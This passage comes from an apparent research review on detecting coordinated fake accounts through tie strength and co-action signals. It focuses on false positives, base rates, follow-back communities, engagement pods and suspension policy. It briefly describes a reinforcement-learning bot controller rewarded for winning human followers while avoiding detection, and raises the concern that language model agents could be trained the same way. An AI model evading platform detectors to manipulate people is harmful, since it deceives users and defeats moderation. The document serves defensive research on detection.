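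This failure is better evidence about the simulation than about detection on Telegram. It could become more relevant to real platforms if many ordinary people let a few language models write their posts, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn.

The simulation would distort tie strength scores in a different way. Only 22% of the simulated links showing who forwarded whom matched links in the real network, compared with 43% for a simple statistical model that copied each channel's forwarding habits. The agents forwarded whatever looked relevant in their feeds and created more than twice as many forwarding links as the real channels had. They also remembered only the last six hours of posts. People keep returning to the same friends and sources, and tie strength largely measures that habit. Ordinary ties in such a simulation would probably be too numerous and too weak, which would make genuine accounts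 look more like fakes.

Other simulations may distort the community structure. Schneider and colleagues cite a finding by Chang and colleagues that language models overestimate political homophily, people's tendency to connect with those who share their politics. Trust propagation already has trouble reaching genuine users in separate communities. If the simulated communities are too separate, it would look less effective in the simulation than it is on a real platform.

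### Persuasion without a visible tie

In some runs, the researchers added each campaign channel to the sources that five ordinary channels read. Those ordinary channels rarely forwarded the campaign's posts. There were two to five forwards in the runs with paraphrased campaigns and none in the runs where each campaign channel used its own voice. But 10 to 15 ordinary channels published their own versions of the campaign's story, in 24 to 50 posts per run. No ordinary channel did so when the campaign was absent from their feeds.

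The campaign had therefore influenced channels that had almost no recorded interaction with it. This might have helped a detector that looks for weak ties to genuine accounts, since other channels hardly ever forwarded the campaign's posts. But the detector would also have had to distinguish the campaign from ordinary channels that few people forward.

Co-action detectors had the opposite problem, because the persuaded channels began to resemble the campaign. In both runs with paraphrased campaigns, the meaning detector flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had repeated the story. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest adding signals such as account history and the direction of influence. Interaction ties could supply some of this information, since a forward shows who published first and who passed it on.

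### The missing test of tie strength

No one seems to have published a test of how well a tie strength score, calculated from the interactions of model-run accounts with known labels, detects those accounts. The graph-based detectors on BotSim's data come closest. They use the links between users who comment, and the data includes comment counts that could serve as weights. But a trained detector can exploit any difference between the human and model-run accounts, and the humans' silence was an obvious difference in this data.

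Qiao and colleagues propose filling this gap by recruiting real people to interact with bots in a virtual environment. An experiment by Kumar and colleagues already had much of this design. It recruited 225 people in the United States to use a research platform for five days, though only 86 were active, and included 80 bots divided among four campaigns. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the experiment to compare how well people and software spot bots.

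A program trained by reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through rewards and penalties, chose the bots' actions. It was rewarded when the bots gained human followers or changed opinions, and penalised when a detector suspended them. This trained it to win attack edges without getting the bots caught, and Schroeder and colleagues fear that language model agents could be trained to do the same.

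The bots' listed actions were posting, following, liking and waiting, but not replying, so the experiment can't show how long someone keeps talking to a fake account. Five days is also little time for a friendship to form, and the participants had reason to be unusually suspicious because they reported suspected bots every day and could earn a bonus for being right. La Gatta and colleagues found that combining these reports with software predictions worked better than using either alone.

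The missing test would need a similar platform, bots that can hold a conversation, and several weeks for ties to form. It would also have to record replies in both directions and include enough people who know each other to show what genuine ties look like there.

An easier first step would be to score every pair of accounts in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, who have released their code. With 50 agents, there are only 1,225 pairs. Scoring them would provide the missing reciprocity figure for ordinary agents and an AUC for each way of interpreting the score. But the ordinary users would still be language models, so we would learn little about how long a real person keeps answering.

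## Genuine users who are wrongly flagged

Many tests use roughly equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts. On a real platform, genuine accounts far outnumber the fake accounts in any campaign, so even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag more genuine accounts than fake ones.

### The arithmetic of rare fakes

Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts belong to a campaign, and a detector finds 80% of them, or 800. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 genuine accounts, or 9,990. Only 800 of the 10,790 flagged accounts are fake, a precision of about 7%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flags 999 genuine accounts and precision rises to about 44%. To reach 90% precision, it could flag only about one in 11,000 genuine accounts.

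The next table shows the precision of the same detector when fakes are rarer or more common.

| Fakes among 1,000,000 accounts | Precision if it flags 1% of genuine accounts | Precision if it flags 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.8% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 89% |
| 50,000 | 81% | 98% |

Facebook as a whole is close to the bottom row. Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up 5% of its daily users in the last quarter of 2025. That figure covers every kind of fake account, and a single political campaign is far smaller. A detector can therefore perform well on fake accounts in general and still be wrong most of the time when it links someone to a campaign.

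Scoring pairs can also produce many false positives by chance, because a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. The lowest p-value in the null model by Silva and colleagues is about 1 in 100,000, so up to five million pairs could get a value that low even if nobody coordinated. Silva and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they warn that their combined scores are not calibrated p-values.

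### People with few ties

A detector that treats weak ties as suspicious may wrongly flag newcomers, isolated people and people who mostly read. For example, a widow who reads a bereavement forum every night but never posts has no returned replies, so the detector could mistake her for a fake account that everyone ignores.

Part of the problem comes from how the analyst handles missing data. Setting reciprocity to 0 for pairs who have never been in contact makes sense for measuring closeness, but in a detector it treats someone who has never approached anybody like someone whom everybody has rejected. It would be fairer to leave an account unscored until it has approached a reasonable number of people.

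Requiring a minimum number of approaches before scoring an account could leave most users without a score, as the activity filter did in the tests by Silva and colleagues. A platform could score more users, though, because its records are more complete. The minimum would also give each new fake account a period in which it can't be detected this way.

### People with close ties

Searching for suspiciously close groups can wrongly flag families, fans, activists and other tight-knit communities. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor tested a detector on real communities, including members of the US Congress, British members of parliament and security researchers. The detector classified the activity of a whole group at a time.

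This version had a precision of up to 0.985 on campaigns and communities it was trained on. On unfamiliar ones, its precision was 0.60 when campaigns made up about a third of the test cases, and 0.28 when they made up about a ninth. Part of the second drop may have come from training on two campaigns instead of five.

The researchers looked at the ten days on which the detector most often mistook a genuine community for a campaign. On three of them, politicians were reacting to an event: the State of the Union address, the president's declaration of a national emergency, and Remembrance Sunday. The other seven days had relatively little coordinated activity, and the researchers found no event that explained the mistakes.

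In one day's classifier, a large connected group whose members reposted one another made the classifier more likely to label the activity genuine. Large clusters that had shared the same links within a minute of each other made it less likely to do so. Dense interaction ties were therefore evidence of a real community in this case, and a detector that treated all density as suspicious would have wrongly counted them as a sign of coordination.

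Co-action ties can also wrongly flag genuine users. On TikTok, Luceri and colleagues found that synchronised posting picked out an apparent marketing campaign and a group promoting alleged donation appeals for families in Gaza. Relatives and volunteers who agreed to post a real appeal at the same time would look much the same. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in telling whether it is authentic.

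### Follow-back accounts

Elmas, Randl and Attia (*#TeamFollowBack*, 2024) studied accounts that follow back anyone who follows them, so that both sides look more popular. They created five blank Twitter accounts with random names, no photos and no tweets, and followed 4,246 randomly chosen active users. Only 142 (3.3%) followed back. When the researchers followed a sample of the followers of some of these users, 36% followed back.

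They found 2,759 follow-back accounts. Software may run many of these, since 44% of those tested followed accounts named "DO NOT FOLLOW BACK" with a stop sign as their picture. But an account that follows back automatically can still belong to a real person who uses it under their own name.

On average, 83% of a follow-back account's contacts were mutual (each account followed the other), compared with 48% for other accounts. The accounts fell into 12 communities, including supporters of Turkey's president, American Democrats and fans of the Korean band BTS. In 11 of these, at least 97% of follows between members were mutual. Few of the BTS fans followed the blank accounts, so most were probably choosing whom to follow, yet their follows were mutual just as often. The sampling exaggerates how common mutual follows were, because the researchers looked for people near known follow-back accounts.

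A score based on replies might not avoid the problem. A sample of tweets from the Iranian community consisted mostly of short exchanges in which people thanked or affirmed each other. If the same people did this every week, they would have frequent, mutual ties and many shared contacts, much like the campaign pair in the worked example.

Follow-back accounts also make it harder to detect fakes by their weak ties. A fake account that joins a follow-back community can gain hundreds of mutual follows, and the median account that followed back did so within eight hours. Twitter banned the practice, but by July 2023 it had suspended only about 6% of the follow-back accounts, compared with 4.3% of ordinary accounts in the random sample. Stricter enforcement would remove some cover for fakes, but it would also remove people who just want a bigger audience.

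### Engagement pods

In an engagement pod, people agree to like and comment on each other's posts. In *The Pod People*, Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) studied 432 pods that organised on Telegram to promote Instagram posts. The researchers collected 1.8 million posts and identified more than 111,000 Instagram users who took part. Pod rules required members to interact with others' posts before sharing a link to their own, and bots often removed members who didn't. Screenshots in *Influencer Cartels* (2024) show pods still operating in March 2024.

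The members are mostly real people who write the comments and give the likes themselves, so their accounts are genuine even though the attention they give is not sincere. Instagram may reasonably discount the likes, but it would be a mistake to treat the members as fake accounts run by one operator.

How strong the ties between pod members look depends on the pod's size and how active the members are. The median pod had 156 users and the largest had 17,301, and half of users sent an average of three or fewer messages per pod. Most pairs in a large pod probably interact once or twice at most, while regulars in a small pod could easily score as high as close friends.

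Weerasinghe and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise posts that had received attention from pods. The AUC was 0.91 for pods that exchanged likes and 0.94 for those that also exchanged comments. The second classifier found 87% of pod posts and wrongly flagged 14% of other posts. If only 1% of Instagram posts came from pods, about 6% of the posts it flagged would be pod posts.

That classifier relied heavily on generic praise such as "great" and "nice", whereas comments on ordinary posts were more conversational. Some of its mistakes involved pods that required longer or more relevant comments. A language model can easily write such comments, so wording is probably a weaker clue now than it was in 2020.

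Pods also seem to attract genuine interest. After members began using pods, 70% of them got at least twice as many comments on posts that the classifier labelled as not shared in a pod. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and some members may have been gaining popularity anyway. But if pods do help, artificial ties may lead to real ones, and a score that only counts interactions doesn't show which came first.

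### States that seemed to work together

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, claimed that the campaigns of thirteen states had deliberately worked together. They counted how often accounts that Twitter had linked to one state's operations reposted, replied to, mentioned or quoted accounts linked to another's, and assumed that all of these interactions were coordinated.

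The high reciprocity figures for Indonesia (0.944), Egypt and the United Arab Emirates together (0.924), and China (0.844) seem to compare totals between countries. Two countries could therefore have a reciprocal tie even if no two accounts did. For example, an Egyptian account could write to one Saudi account, while a different Saudi account wrote to a different Egyptian one.

The interactions were also a tiny part of what the accounts posted. The Saudi accounts produced 32.3 million tweets, of which 8,650, or about one in 3,700, were interactions with another state's campaign. Two busy groups that follow the same news will sometimes interact by chance.

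In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Valeria Pantè, David Axelrod and colleagues re-examined the claim in 2025. As a baseline, they used ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics during the same period. They gave each account i a suspiciousness score for its dealings with country c:

score = (S_ic / S_i) × (S_ic / P_c)

Here S_ic is the number of times account i reposted or replied to that country's accounts, S_i is its total number of reposts or replies, and P_c is the number of original posts by that country's accounts. Suppose an account sends 10 of its 50 replies to a campaign with 1,000 posts. Its score is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002. An account that sends 10 of its 5,000 replies to a campaign with 100,000 posts scores 10,000 times lower, although both accounts sent 10 replies.

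The researchers then tested whether campaign accounts scored higher than the ordinary ones. They also compared what accounts from different countries shared and wrote. None of their 197 tests found significant evidence of coordination between states. Egypt and the Emirates had seemed linked to Qatar, but the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, so ordinary users discussing the same topics could easily have produced the pattern.

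The re-examination doesn't rule out cooperation between states. By my count, it covered only seven of the original thirteen countries or groups of countries, and left out Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, two of the four with the highest reported reciprocity. It also had only 29 Qatari campaign accounts to examine.

Details in the original study suggest other explanations. Cuban, Venezuelan and Honduran accounts often reposted an Iranian state news outlet, which people can do without coordinating with Iran. Many of the Cuban and Venezuelan accounts belonged to "teams" that promoted their own members, and one hashtag found across the campaigns means "follow me and I'll follow you". Some of what looked like cooperation between two governments may have been the same follow-back culture that Elmas, Randl and Attia found elsewhere.

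### What a null model has to include

A null model for replies can start from how active people are. If A sent a number of replies, B received a number, and everyone together sent N, the number we would expect from A to B by chance is

A's replies sent × B's replies received / N

Suppose account A sent 200 replies, account B received 300, and the platform had 1,000,000 in total. The expected number of replies from A to B is 0.06, so 12 looks extremely high. Now suppose A and B belong to a choir and write only in its group, where members sent 4,000 replies in total. The expected number within the group is 15, so 12 is slightly low.

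Silva and colleagues use a null model that leaves out topics, communities and time. They acknowledge that the overlap it detects may therefore reflect shared interests. Choosing comparison accounts that discuss the same topics, as Pantè and colleagues did, can reduce this problem.

The adjustment can also overcorrect. If a campaign's fake accounts interact only with one another and the analyst treats them as a community, the null model will predict frequent interaction among them, and the campaign will look normal. Silva and colleagues' model has a milder version of this problem, since coordinated accounts may inflate the item popularity it uses as a baseline. The formula can't determine which shared interests are innocent, so the analyst has to decide.

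### People who write with a model and people who believe a campaign

A tie strength score doesn't penalise someone for using a language model to translate or polish their replies, but measures against AI-made content can. In *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, Constantin (2026) reports that YouTube removed 16 channels with 4.7 billion views, and that human creators who don't show their faces say the crackdown penalises them too.

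A model can affect a genuine person's score if it also decides whom to answer. Suppose a baker lets an agent reply to everyone who writes to her. The account still represents her, but she now has nearly perfect reciprocity with hundreds of strangers, including any fakes that write to her. Trust propagation depends on genuine users not answering fakes, so her agent would help fakes as follow-back accounts do.

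Campaigns also draw in people who don't know who runs them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a Chinese network aimed at Taiwan that asked individuals to submit grievances about domestic affairs. A genuine user who sent in a true complaint about a hospital would have an interaction tie to the campaign, and co-action ties if she then shared its posts, even though she was speaking for herself. Her earlier friendships and interests might help clear her, but a newcomer wouldn't have that history.

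### Review or automatic suspension

With a precision of 7%, automatic suspension would remove more than twelve genuine users for every fake. The score would still be useful for choosing accounts to review, because a reviewer would find one fake in every 13 or 14 flagged accounts, compared with one in 1,000 accounts picked at random. Checking all 10,790 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours.

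Reviewers can also consider evidence that the score leaves out, such as whether fifty accounts log in from the same device. But they still make mistakes, and if they judged 90% of the flagged accounts correctly, they would suspend 720 fakes and 999 genuine users. They may also be too quick to assume that a flagged account is fake, so mixing in some unflagged accounts without telling reviewers which accounts were flagged would help.

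Vargas, Emami and Traynor intended their detector to provide evidence for human analysts, and thought it needed more work before anyone used it at scale. I think the same applies to tie strength scores, since nobody has measured their false positive rate on model-run campaigns. Even if the average rate were acceptable, the rate could be much higher in some communities, as in the Telegram tests.

The case for automatic suspension rests on volume and speed. Meta acted on 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, or about 12 million a day, which is too many for people to review. A campaign may also need only the last three days before an election, so a slow review could come too late. Suspending an account within minutes of registration does a genuine owner relatively little harm, because there are no friends or photos to lose yet. But at that point there is almost no data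 from which to calculate a tie strength score.

Meta already relies on automation much more for some violations than for others. In the European Union in the first half of 2025, automation accounted for 99% of the spam removed from Facebook but only 15% of the bullying and harassment, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Judging whether a close group is a family, a protest movement or a troll farm is more like judging bullying than spam, because it also depends on context. Meta also uses AI to select accounts for human review, based on how severe the possible violation is, how likely it is to be a violation and how widely the content is spreading.

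Platforms can also restrict an account temporarily. *YouTube halts uploads on suspected hacked channels, typically for 24 hours* (Rijo, 2026) describes a pause that lasts while YouTube reviews the channel. *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026) reports a test in which YouTube gives some channels facing termination for spam 30 days to fix or delete the offending videos. Neither measure targets coordinated fakes, and 30 days' notice would give a campaign plenty of time to finish. But limiting how often a flagged account can post while someone checks it would slow a campaign and harm a genuine user much less than a ban would.

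### What platforms disclose about their mistakes

Platforms publish little that would help estimate how often they wrongly suspend people for coordination. In its H1 2026 reports, Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That could still be up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion pieces. The percentage is a share of everything posted, not of removals, and it doesn't cover suspended accounts.

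Appeals give another partial view. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of users' appeals in the European Union in late 2025 and rejected 48%. The rest were duplicates. These figures combine decisions about content and accounts. They also don't give an error rate, because people who know they broke the rules may not appeal, and some wrongly suspended users give up.

Even an independent body may not see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that people in the EU brought against platforms between April 2025 and March 2026, including some over suspended accounts. According to MyJoyOnline, Meta provided the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about account bans. More than 500 people also complained to the BBC about Facebook and Instagram bans, and Meta often reversed the bans when the BBC raised individual cases.

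A suspension based on tie strength would be particularly hard to appeal. The evidence would be a pattern across many accounts rather than a post the user could defend, and explaining the pattern in detail would help operators of fake accounts avoid it. A platform could at least estimate its errors by having staff thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged accounts before it acts on any of them. Takedown lists can't replace this sample, because they list anyone the platform banned by mistake as a fake. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has agreed to examine for the first time how Meta disables accounts.
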